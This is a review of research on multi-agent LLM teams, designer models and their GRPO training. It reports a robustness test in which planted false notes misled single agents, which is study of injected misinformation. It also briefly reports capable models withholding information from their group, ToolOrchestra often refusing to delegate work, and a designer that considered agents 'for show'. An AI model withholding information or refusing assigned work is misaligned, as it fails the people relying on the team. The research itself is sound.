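Yang and Shi ran further tests on those two combinations and the one that was level. They ran the team without a token limit, then gave a single agent the team's original limit and had it plan and review every step in one context.

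| Model and company | Single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team | Team without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telephone | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

With no budget limit, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent by writing 5.5 times as many tokens. Across the thirteen combinations, about a third of the team's conversations ended because it had used up its budget, and these account for 74% of the average loss. The team also failed to make a required change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent. The team made wrong changes to the database in 43 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that could be chance. The usual argument for dividing the work here is that a separate check will stop such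 changes.

Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in the agent team. The planner never saw the tool schemas, which define each tool's name and inputs. Of its orders to change the database, 13% named a tool that doesn't exist and 19% used the wrong names for the inputs. The database agent refused or diverted another 41%. Only 25% of the orders went through exactly as issued, while the published plan required 90%. In a small trial where the planner could see the schemas, 13 of 18 orders went through, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix.

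The single agent that planned and reviewed could see the definitions. Its scores suggest that planning itself did little harm, but we can't tell from them whether the team lost because it divided the work or because its planner lacked the definitions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general. It also tested only one arrangement, while Kim and colleagues checked their rule against the best of four.

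One result did fit the rule. When a different model played the customers, GPT-5-nano's single agent scored 37.3% on the airline tasks and the team scored 10 points higher. This was one of many comparisons, and the change from the original result could be due to chance.

Yang and Shi also tested whether a team's gain shrinks as the model gets better. A lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the team's apparent gain by the same amount, so ability and gain will seem linked even if they are not. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. The slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is too wide to show whether gains shrink with ability.

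They say the losses occur because a conversation can't be divided in advance, as the customer supplies the information bit by bit. PlanCraft had a similar problem, since each step had to wait for the one before.

### Five properties of a task

Real benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Ke and colleagues built MASBench to vary one property at a time. Its problems are mostly arithmetic word problems, generated by a program that first draws a graph of subtasks and the links between them. They trained a designer on each property and compared its teams of frozen executors with a single agent that used the same model.

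| Property | What it counts | Qwen2.5 7B as executor | GPT-OSS-120B as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain, where each needs the one before | No gain | No gain |
| Horizon | Intermediate answers to carry forward and report | Gain | No gain |
| Breadth | Results that feed into a single step | Gain | No gain |
| Parallel | Subproblems that don't depend on each other | Gain | No gain |
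| Robustness | Subtasks that come with a false note | Gain | Gain |

The weak executor gained from a team on every task structure except long chains. A single chain of thought already works through those steps in order, so dividing them among agents only adds messages. The strong executor could handle the other structures alone and gained nothing from a team. Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when the executor is capable but can't yet manage the task's structure reliably. This agrees with the general idea behind the 45% rule but doesn't confirm any particular number.

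The comparison favours the teams because the designer trained on thousands of problems of the same kind, while the single agent had no training and only one chain of thought. The compute budgets were not matched, so some of the weak executor's gain may come from extra compute.

The robustness result is the most striking because the single agent's accuracy fell almost to zero. In one example, the text gives the magic number for "open-elephant" as 7953166, but a planted note then instructs the reader to verify the information and gives the number as 5614226. The single agent often accepted the note without checking. The trained designer gave the conflicting subtasks to different executors and added a final agent, with a prompt that warned it about the false information and told it how to respond.

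The team's gain may come from the designer's training, so it doesn't establish that several agents are harder to fool than one. The designer had trained on 3,000 problems with planted notes and could have learned that the notes were false, then warned its agents in their prompts. The single agent had neither the training nor a warning. A fairer baseline would be a single agent warned in its prompt that some notes may be wrong. If it did as well as the team, the gain would come from the warning, which a builder could add with a few extra tokens.

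Ke and colleagues ruled out the token limit as the explanation for the team's advantage on planted notes. In the main experiments, executors could write only 512 tokens by default, which might have been too few for the single agent. The advantage remained when the researchers raised the limit to 120,000 tokens and let the executors reason for longer.

### Models too weak for a discussion

The weak executor's gains on MASBench seem to conflict with *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which found that small models do worse as the team grows. The study ran discussions among one to eight copies of a model, each with its own personality, beliefs and expertise, which the model had made up. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the answer.

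With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on six subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell steadily as the number of agents rose. With the 70B and 72B versions, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell. On abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5 72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight.

These figures come from a version of the experiment where the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with filler text. The rise and fall remained, so long contexts alone don't explain the decline. The decline also appeared when the agents debated in AutoGen, a widely used framework for multi-agent conversations, and spoke in a different order.

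How much scores fell as agents were added depended on the subject. In reasoning subjects such as algebra and formal logic, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, Llama 3.1 70B scored 27 points lower with eight agents than with one. Mistakes did less harm in philosophy, because several agents repeating the right answer could outweigh an earlier error. On AIME 2025, single agents did far better than discussions among agents.

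Each subject had only 17 questions, each run three times. Two questions account for the whole rise from 60.8% to 72.5%, so the result doesn't establish four as the best team size. The steady decline of the small models across subjects is more reliable, though those models were released in 2024.

Teams did help in MASBench, which used the same small Qwen model as its weak executor. This is probably because each MASBench executor receives one piece of the problem in a prompt written for it, while an agent in the discussion has to follow a growing transcript and decide which parts to believe. This evidence suggests that small models are poor at open discussion but may still be useful in a team if a designer model divides the work for them.

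### When each agent has read something different

In most of the mathematics and science tests in the earlier sections, every agent reads the same problem. Agents in that position can't pool any new information, because none of them has any that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this in the PACE paper. Let Y be the correct answer, S the text that every agent sees, X₁ to X_K the private evidence of each of K agents, and H everything they write to each other. Then

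I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S).

Here "| S" means the reader already knows S. If the private evidence adds nothing, both sides are zero.

Like Tran and Kiela's theorem, this assumes a perfect reader, so real models can still benefit from discussing a shared text, just as they can from extra samples. A team has a more distinctive advantage if it can check its work with outside tools, if its members use models that make different mistakes, or if each member has evidence the others lack.

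Private evidence can be valuable even when no single piece looks important. Suppose three agents each hold a random private digit, 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the sum of the digits is odd. A team that knows only two of the digits has an even chance of guessing the answer, the same as a team that knows none, while a team that knows all three can work it out. An agent can't tell from its own digit that it matters.

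To test whether agents pool their evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave them a hidden profile, a type of task that psychologists use to study groups of people. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. The agents could find the right answer by sharing what they knew.

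| Arrangement | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote among the five agents | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers from partial evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 34,819 | 24.8% |
| Random choice | none | 25.0% |

Voting made the results worse because most of the individual answers were wrong. The debate did better than the vote, but worse than both a random choice and a control in which the agents received messages about other questions, so there was no sign that the real messages helped.

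The logs show two reasons for this. The agents rarely shared everything, and all five mentioned both of their private criteria on only 6% of questions. The agents also followed each other. In the first round, 79% of answers named the wrong candidate. An agent that had named the wrong candidate changed its answer 4% of the time when the other four agents had named the same one, compared with 63% when the messages it received came from unrelated questions.

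The test used one small model, and a stronger one might share more, but ability alone may not be enough. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test of eight models told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped the models that withheld information, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of those that lacked the skill.

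A designer can write such rules into the prompts, for instance by telling every agent to list all its evidence before giving an opinion. The designer should first check whether the evidence fits in one context. On the hidden profile, a single agent that read everything was right five times as often as the debate and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

### Research teams in practice

Splitting the evidence makes more sense when there is too much of it for one agent to read. Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes such a case. A lead agent breaks the user's question into parts and starts several sub-agents. Each searches the web in its own context and reports its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to read every page. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single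 Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. Much of the team's lead may therefore come from using more compute. A single agent might not be able to use that many tokens as well, though, because everything it read would have to pass through one context window.

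Anthropic recommends teams for broad questions with several lines of inquiry that can run at the same time, and for material that exceeds a single context window. Financial analysis, the only task with a large gain in the study by Kim and colleagues, also has lines of inquiry that can run at the same time. In both cases the sub-agents start from the same question but soon have different evidence, and none has to wait for another's result. The lead agent's last step resembles breadth in MASBench, where many results feed into a single answer.

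Anthropic's post advises against teams when the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, as in most programming tasks. Every team that Kim and colleagues (2026) tried on SWE-bench Verified scored below the single agent, some slightly and some clearly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

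## How a designer model picks and writes a team

The findings about which problems gain from more agents describe kinds of task, but a designer model has to choose a team for one problem, usually before any agent has tried to solve it. It then has to turn that choice into something a computer can run. Designers differ in what information they have when they choose, how much of the team they write themselves, and whether they can change the plan once results come in.

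### The lottery problem, from text to script

*MetaAgent-X* uses a lottery problem from AIME 2024 to show a designer's full output for the simplest structure. Jen picks four distinct numbers from 1 to 10, and a draw then selects four numbers at random. She wins a prize if at least two of hers match, and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize given that she won a prize, and then add the fraction's numerator and denominator.

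The designer receives the problem text and a prompt that tells the model to act as a designer, since the same weights also serve as executors. Its reply has seven parts:

- Problem type: mathematics, as opposed to code.
- Analysis: the designer restates the rules, writes the answer as P(grand prize) / P(prize), and notes that only one possible draw matches all four of Jen's numbers.
- Pattern: a single agent.
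- Reason: the problem is straightforward counting, so it needs neither several perspectives nor repeated refinement.
- Agents: one, called MathSolver, with a list of points its prompt should stress.
- Order of work: the agent reads the problem, reasons and answers.
- Script: a Python program that creates the agent and runs it on the problem.

The prompt inside the script combines general advice, such as working in small steps, with the rules of the lottery, the formula and the required answer format. MathSolver then counted the 210 possible draws. One matches all four numbers, 24 match three and 90 match two, so 115 draws win a prize. The probability that a winning draw matches all four numbers is therefore 1/115. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116, which is correct.

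The designer had done much of the work before the agent started, since only the count of winning draws was missing. Its reason for using one agent is a qualitative judgement. The output includes no estimate of how often one agent would succeed on this problem or how much a team would add.

### The building blocks of a script

The scripts are short because the framework supplies ready-made parts. An agent block takes a name, a prompt, a set of tools and a limit on turns. An ensemble block takes a list of solvers and a judge, and a reflection block takes a solver and a critic and runs them in a loop. The designer can also define tools. In the script for the array-eversion program, it wrote a function that runs Python code for up to 30 seconds and described it so that both agents could call it.

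*MetaAgent-X* measured how much the scripts vary within these patterns. Across 2,574 workflows, the designer used 54 different role names, and 77.5% of agents had a unique prompt. The paper concludes that each workflow is a new program for its problem rather than a filled-in template.

That conclusion is too strong. Two prompts count as different if a single character differs, and many prompts restate the problem, so they are unique even when the rest is standard text. The designer also reused its roles heavily, with 54 names across 2,574 workflows. For example, the printed ensembles for the digit grid and the circle packing both have an algebraic, a geometric and a combinatorial solver.

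The advice, such as the right and wrong hints about the circle-packing problem, does change from problem to problem. A builder who reads the scripts should check the hints as closely as the structure, because a wrong hint can mislead even a solver that received the problem correctly.

### Scripts and function calls

A script can express any arrangement that a program can, including new tools and unusual orders of work. The trained designers MAS-GPT (Ye and colleagues) and FlowReasoner (Gao and colleagues) also write Python. Wu and Lu (2026) note in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* that a FlowReasoner program gives its subtasks to the same model under different roles.

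A designer that writes its team as code can fail to produce a valid one. When Ke and colleagues ran MAS-GPT, it often produced no valid team and fell back on a self-consistency vote. It scored 58.8% on AIME 2024, about a point above the vote alone, so much of its score may come from the fallback. MAS-Zero, which also writes teams as code, produced no valid teams when its designer was a 7-billion-parameter model.

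Code also becomes unwieldy when the agents are complicated. Ke and colleagues point out that a designer may have to read or even reproduce the code of an agent that searches the web over many turns. Their designer calls functions instead. It picks an agent from a list (plain chain of thought, vote, debate, solver with a critic, or web search) and fills in a few fields, such as the agent's input. For several agents, it also lists which output goes to which agent. A fixed program then checks that the connections contain no loops and lead to exactly one final agent, and builds the team.

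The designer can't break an agent's inner workings this way, but it can't adjust them either. The vote always uses five samples, and the designer can't shorten the debate for an easier problem.

The user also tells the designer to use either at most one agent or any number. Ke and colleagues set the one-agent limit for AIME and GPQA, and no limit for two benchmarks that need information from several sources, so they made part of the choice in advance for whole benchmarks. This is sensible when a builder knows what kind of problem will arrive, but it leaves the designer less to decide.

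### Labels for subtasks

In Wu and Lu's DeOrch, the designer first splits the problem into at most eight subtasks and records which depend on which. In a second pass, it gives each subtask a number of agents and one of five labels that specify the structure: "single", "debate", "ensemble" (the system combines several answers), "select" (an ensemble with a judge) or "review" (reflection with one or more critics).

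A separate matcher decides which models do the work. It scores models for a new subtask by their results on similar tasks, using a record of how each model did on 55,676 test tasks. Between the two passes, the matcher gives the designer six numbers that describe the available models as a group. One estimates how well the best model will do, and another estimates how often a second model succeeds where the best one fails. The designer can use these numbers to decide whether a second agent is likely to help, which the *MetaAgent-X* designer has to guess from the problem text.

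Because the designer never names a model, a builder can change the models without retraining the designer. When Wu and Lu switched to four models that had never been used with the designer, DeOrch scored 50.2% on average over eight benchmarks, compared with 40.8% for the best of the four alone. But adding a model requires about 56,000 runs to build its record.

The best evidence on the labels' value comes from an ablation, a test with one part of the system switched off. With its normal models, DeOrch scored 51.5% and made 5.35 calls to executors per problem. When Wu and Lu kept the subtasks but forced every label to "single", it scored 50.4% with 1.68 calls. The best single model scored 39.2% with one call. Nearly all the gain over the best single model therefore came from splitting the problem and matching models to the parts. Ensembles, debates and reviews added 1.1 points and more than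 tripled the calls, and the paper gives no margin of error for a difference that small.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

A designer can be a small network instead of a language model. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) train one called ARC. It receives a numerical summary of the question's meaning and a few surface features, such as the question's length and how many numbers it contains. ARC then picks one of nine workflows, a set of tools for each of two agents, and one of three token budgets for each of three agents.

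That makes 9 × 16² × 3³ = 62,208 combinations, of which 41,904 are valid. The network can't pick invalid ones, such as a single-agent workflow that gives tools to a second agent. A second network then assembles each agent's prompt from a library of short instructions.

This choice takes almost no compute and always produces a working team, but the network can't write advice about the problem at hand. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ARC scored 64.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B, while a method that only improves the prompt scored 87.1%. Taparia and colleagues attribute the gap to the other method's prompt, which contains about 1,100 tokens of medical reasoning advice, compared with about 50 tokens for a typical instruction in their library. For specialised subjects, what the agents know how to do may matter more than how the designer arranges them.

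ARC's scores also depend on the kind of question it trained on, even with the same model. The version trained on grade-school mathematics scored 57.0% on MedQA. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the version trained on web questions scored 2.0%, and the version trained on GAIA scored 6.0%.

MaAS builds each team from a trained network of operators, which are ready-made steps such as a chain of thought or a debate. The network has up to four layers, and for each problem MaAS activates some operators and can stop before the last layer. It can build more combinations than a list of nine workflows, but only from operators that its developers supplied. Its reported results vary widely. On AIME 2024, *MetaAgent-X* reports 45.8% for MaAS with Qwen3 8B, against 18.3% for a single agent. Ke and colleagues report 32.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, against 50.0% for one chain of thought.

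AFlow and ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) search for one workflow per benchmark in advance, so a builder can read and test it before using it, and no designer has to run for each problem. But the search has to suit the model that runs the workflow. With Qwen3 8B, the best workflow that AFlow's developers had released for mathematics scored 35.3% on OlympiadBench, where a single agent scored 55.0%. In Ke and colleagues' tests, AFlow scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, about the same as a debate, but used nearly four times as many calls. That count may include some of the search.

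### Deciding once or turn by turn

All these designers decide on the team before the first executor starts. Ke and colleagues argue for this because the designer can plan the whole team together, instead of adding one agent at a time and passing on errors from earlier steps. The designer also needs only one call, and independent agents can run at the same time.

They compared their designer with ToolOrchestra, which decides step by step. On AIME 2024, ToolOrchestra made 1,319 model calls and scored 23.3%, while their designer made 51 calls and scored 66.3%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because ToolOrchestra had trained with other executors and often refused to call any agent. The 51 calls are also hard to explain, because the designer mostly chose the solver with a critic or the debate, which made 112 and 332 calls respectively when they ran alone on the same problems. The count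 may leave out calls made inside an agent.

A designer that decides turn by turn can react to what the agents find. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a central model, called the puppeteer, that activates one agent at a time. Each agent combines a model with a way of reasoning, such as critique or summarising, and possibly tools. After each step, the puppeteer reads the updated state of the task and chooses the next agent or ends the run. By default it takes at most four steps, follows up to three paths in parallel and combines the results by majority vote. The puppeteer starts from a 70-billion-parameter model, so it was much larger than the agents in the tests that used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

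*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) gives the designer three actions. "Discover" starts a new solver on an approach that the designer describes, "compare" has an agent read several solutions and write a better one, and "accept" sends a solution to a verifier that tries to refute it. If the verifier disagrees, it writes its own solution and the work continues. The designer can make 20 worker calls, and the count restarts each time the verifier disagrees, but the designer can use "accept" at most five times.

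On the digit grid, such a designer could have seen the answers 90 and 45 and asked for a comparison. If two solvers had agreed on 45, it could have gone straight to the verifier. This may not save time or compute overall, because the designer rereads the history on every turn and each turn has to wait for the previous one.

Meng and Zhang's tests are unusually fair because they matched the rival methods on cost per problem. They ran three models on two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming set LiveCodeBench. A designer that decides turn by turn scored 9.0 points higher on average than a single run, at 9 to 22 times the cost. A fixed arrangement, in which one call reads several independent solutions and writes an answer, scored 7.4 points higher than a single run, at about the same cost as the designer. The designer beat the fixed arrangement in three of the six pairings of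 model and benchmark, tied in two and lost in one. Each benchmark had only 50 problems, so the 1.6-point lead doesn't establish that deciding turn by turn is better. Deciding turn by turn also makes the cost of a problem hard to predict, which matters to builders with a fixed budget.

A builder that makes a single decision can get some of the same flexibility by writing a condition into the script, such as one that skips the judge when all the solvers agree. None of the scripts printed in *MetaAgent-X* contains such a condition.

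### When a team is worth its cost

A designer that had good estimates could choose by a simple rule. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the chance that a structure gives one, and c its cost. The best structure is the one with the highest

V × p − c.

Taparia and colleagues use another form of the same rule, 1 for a right answer minus a weight times the cost, where the weight corresponds to 1/V.

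The table uses the running example, a problem that one agent solves 40% of the time. It gives all costs in runs, where one run costs 10,500 units. It assumes that the solvers' mistakes are independent, that the judge finds a right answer 70% of the time when there is one, and that the critic turns 10% of right answers into wrong ones. A team is worth its extra cost once V exceeds that cost divided by the extra accuracy. For the ensemble, that is 2.86 / 0.149, or about 19 runs.

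| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost in runs | Pays once a right answer is worth | V × p − c if V is 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 40.0% | 1.0 | – | 11.0 |
| Ensemble of three with a judge | 54.9% | 3.9 | 19 runs | 12.6 |
| Reflection, critic repairs 20% of errors | 48.0% | 2.7 | 21 runs | 11.7 |
| Reflection, critic repairs 30% of errors | 54.0% | 2.7 | 12 runs | 13.5 |
| Four-sample vote | 61.1% | 4.0 | 14 runs | 14.3 |

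If a run costs one cent, the ensemble pays for itself once a right answer is worth more than 19 cents, as it easily is in most uses. The stronger objection to the ensemble is the four-sample vote in the last row, which a designer limited to the three team structures can't pick.

The choice among the three is also very sensitive to how many errors the critic repairs. If it repairs 20%, reflection is never the best, but if it repairs 30%, reflection is the best whenever an answer is worth between 12 and about 130 runs. A designer would have to know the repair rate to within a few points, and most designers have only the problem text to judge it from.

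The solvers' independence matters just as much. With the correlated solvers from the ensemble example, the ensemble's accuracy falls to 39.5%, slightly below a single agent's. The ensemble is then never a better choice than a single agent, while the vote still is once a right answer is worth about 28 runs.

On easy problems the rule nearly always favours one agent. If a single agent solves a problem like the lottery one 95% of the time, even a perfect ensemble gains only five percentage points, so the rule favours the ensemble only if a right answer is worth at least 57 runs.

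The designer's own call adds to the cost. If it reads the problem and 2,000 tokens of instructions, then writes 1,200 tokens, roughly the length of its output on the lottery problem, the call costs 8,500 units, or about 0.8 of a run. With that included, a designer that picks the ensemble is worth using over a single agent only if a right answer is worth at least about 25 runs. For reflection, the threshold is 32 runs, or 18 with the better critic.

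If a builder already runs an ensemble on every problem, a designer saves 2.86 runs each time it picks one agent instead. It has to do this on at least 28% of problems, without losing accuracy, to offset the compute it uses itself. If the fixed structure is reflection, the share is 47%. On AIME 2024, the trained designer in *MetaAgent-X* chose a single agent for only 19% of problems, so by these figures it would have to improve accuracy to justify its extra compute.

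A designer learns these trade-offs only if its training reward penalizes extra calls. The rewards in *MetaAgent-X* and in the work of Ke and colleagues have no such penalty, so any gain in accuracy justifies any number of calls. Wu and Lu cut the reward for a right answer by about 1% for every call. Applying this formula to their average results gives 0.488 for the full system and 0.496 for the version that uses one agent per subtask. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over benchmarks, but by the system's own reward formula, the extra agents weren't worth the added calls.

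### Designers that solve the problem first

A designer that reasons at length about a problem may solve it, then hand the problem to a single agent that starts over. Ke and colleagues found this when they compared two designers on MASBench, their set of generated problems. One was Qwen2.5 7B, which is tuned to follow instructions and doesn't think at length before answering, and the other was GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Both directed the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

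The smaller, instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better as a designer than the larger reasoning model, even though reasoning models are usually better solvers. During training, the reasoning model came to use one agent most of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B most often used three. A reasoning model of the same size as Qwen2.5 7B also did worse, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the gap.

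In one printed example, the problem is to find the number of moose in an imaginary park. The reasoning model worked through the equations in its thinking tokens and got 42. It considered using several agents for show, but decided that one was simplest. It left that agent's input empty, so the agent received only the original question and none of the designer's work. The agent answered 21. The team that Qwen2.5 7B designed answered 19, which matches the answer key.

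The designer may have been right. The answers printed for MASBench problems fit arithmetic that restarts from zero at 23, so that 42 becomes 19, though the printed question doesn't mention this rule. If the answer key uses the rule here too, the designer replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

In the running example, a designer that writes a 2,000-token solution before its 1,200-token plan uses about 1.8 runs. The single agent it then picks brings the total to 2.8 runs for one answer, and the designer's own solution goes unused. This is slightly more than reflection uses, and it doesn't include a critic.

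Ke and colleagues suggest that reasoning models behave this way because their training rewards them for solving problems, not for delegating them. Choosing one agent for the moose problem may not have been a mistake, since each step depends on the one before, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing from a team on such problems. But the designer wasted work by solving the problem without passing on its solution.

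Strong models aren't automatically good designers either. With the same executors, GPT-5 as an untrained designer scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, below the 57.5% of a five-sample vote. When Wu and Lu used Qwen3.8-27B as the designer without further training, the system scored 36.6%, below the best single model's 39.2%.

Meng and Zhang try to prevent this by forbidding the designer to solve anything. It may reply only with actions, and on short-answer questions it sees a summary of each solution's steps instead of the full solution, partly because full solutions would make it more likely to work on the problem itself. The designer could still work on the problem in its thinking tokens, which these rules don't cover, and their models ran at the highest reasoning effort.

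Another remedy is to let the designer answer the problem itself, as the low setting of Ke and colleagues allows. This makes sense when the designer solves problems at least as well as its executors. In *MetaAgent-X* the designer and executors are the same model, so a solution in the designer's analysis is about as good as one from a solver. The script could pass it to the judge as a candidate.

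## Training the designer and the executors

General models make mediocre designers without training, as the results for GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B showed. A designer improves by writing many teams and learning which ones reach the right answer. *MetaAgent-X* and several other projects train the designer in two stages. In the first, called the cold start, the model imitates examples from a stronger model. In the second, it learns from its own results by reinforcement learning.

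### The cold start

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but if a small model has never seen the workflow framework, most of its scripts will probably crash. *MetaAgent-X* therefore took examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. For each training question, DeepSeek-V3.2 read a few sample scripts drawn from a bank of templates, such as a single agent, an ensemble, a solver with a critic and a solver with a tester, and wrote a complete new script. *MetaAgent-X* ran several scripts per question and recorded what the designer and every executor wrote.

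Keeping only runs that ended in a right answer left 3,000 designer examples and 8,000 executor examples. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets taught Qwen3 to write scripts and to play the roles inside them.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 when it answered directly and 66.7% when it wrote and ran a multi-agent workflow, a difference of one problem. Its examples can therefore teach a small model how to write a working script, but they are weak evidence about when a team is worth using.

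A right answer also doesn't guarantee a good team. The digit-grid run would pass a filter that checks only the final answer, although two of its three solvers failed. *DynaFlow* (2026) fine-tuned a designer on demonstrations that reached the right answer and left the solving to the executors. The designer's teams still went wrong because information got lost between agents or because the designer misjudged something. *DynaFlow* then had a language model rate the quality of each design and used the ratings to select better demonstrations.

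Ke and colleagues start reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 7B. Their designer only has to fill in the fields of a function call, and its prompt contains worked examples, so it can produce valid teams from the beginning.

### What the reward measures

The reward in *MetaAgent-X* for one run of a team is

R = C + 0.4 × F.

C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. For mathematics, a symbolic algebra program compares the answer with the key, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. For coding problems, the submitted program must pass every hidden test within the time and memory limits. F rewards a final answer in the required format and messages that agents put between the agreed markers. If F runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted run earns 1.4 with a right answer and 0.4 with a wrong one.

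Ke and colleagues use only the right-or-wrong part, and Llama 3.3 70B marks the answers to questions outside mathematics. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) also subtracts the money and time a run used. As a side effect, a failed run that used less money and time scores higher than one that used more. Wu and Lu avoid this by multiplying the result by a penalty for each call, so every failed run earns zero.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

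All of these projects use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close variant. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train a mathematics model. GRPO scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. If the attempts earn rewards R₁ to R_K, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / standard deviation of the K rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model makes 32 attempts at a problem and 8 succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only 2 of the 32 succeed, each success gets +3.87. If all 32 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO can therefore train the model only on problems that it sometimes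 solves.

The update increases the group's average of

min( ρᵢ × Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ).

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good attempt more than 20% more likely or a bad attempt more than 20% less likely. This stops one lucky group from changing the model too much. Ke and colleagues compute the ratio for each token and also subtract a penalty when the designer drifts too far from a reference model.

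When rewards barely differ, dividing by their standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a large advantage. *ToolOrchestra* drops any batch of attempts whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1. It also drops attempts with badly formatted or invalid output.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a script has a sensible structure but one misleading hint, and the team fails, the update makes both the structure and the hint less likely. Working out which decisions led to success or failure is called credit assignment, and it is the main difficulty in training designers.

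### Training only the designer

The simplest approach keeps the executors frozen and treats them as part of the designer's environment. Ke and colleagues trained on 64 problems per step with 32 attempts at each, or 2,048 teams per step.

The mathematics designer had to choose between answering each problem itself and passing it to one of four kinds of agent. After only 20 training steps, or about 1,280 problems, it was handing every AIME 2024 problem to a single sub-agent. The executor, GPT-OSS-120B, was much stronger than the designer, so delegating was easy to learn, and the short training time is weak evidence of how fast a designer can learn subtler choices.

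The choice of training problems also strongly affects what the designer learns. Ke and colleagues trained one designer on all five MASBench properties together, and it did about as well on each property as designers trained on that property alone. When they left problems with planted false notes out of the training, the designer's accuracy on such problems stayed near zero, like that of the untrained single agent. This strengthens the suspicion that the trained team resisted false notes because the designer had learned to expect them.

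Freezing the executors lets a builder use models that only their owners can train. The builder then needs training hardware only for the designer, which can be small. In Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, a designer with 7 billion parameters learned to direct GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models.

*MetaAgent-X* argues that frozen executors put a hard limit on what the designer can achieve. *HarnessX* (2026) makes a similar argument about the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control flow around a model. Once the harness supplies the right tools and context, further progress depends on whether the frozen model can use them. *HarnessX* also describes the reverse case, in which a model trained inside a fixed harness gains skills that the harness never uses.

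The argument is sound, but the ceiling can be well above the score of any one executor. Wu and Lu's trained designer beat the best of its frozen executors by about 12 points. A builder who can call strong models probably has more to gain from a better designer, while one limited to 8-billion-parameter executors has more reason to train them too.

*MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite arrangement, where the team's structure is fixed and training changes only the executors. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over AIME, AMC (an easier school competition) and MATH-500. Both arrangements make four calls per problem.

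| Arrangement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Four-sample vote | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Debate, two agents and two rounds | 19.5% | 32.1% |

Training the executors to debate moved debate from about one point behind the vote to about two points ahead. Training itself had a much larger effect, raising the vote's score by nearly ten points. The debaters also used tokens to read each other's answers, so the vote would have had more samples at equal total tokens.

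### Four designs, four runs each

*MetaAgent-X* trains the designer and the executors together, with one set of weights for both roles. Each training step uses eight problems, half mathematics and half programming. The designer writes four scripts for each problem, and the executors run each script four times, for a total of 16 runs per problem.

The method scores a design by comparing the average result of its four runs with the averages of the other three designs. For example, the four designs might succeed in 3, 2, 2 and 1 of their runs.

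| Design | Successes in four runs | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.75 | +1.41 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −1.41 |

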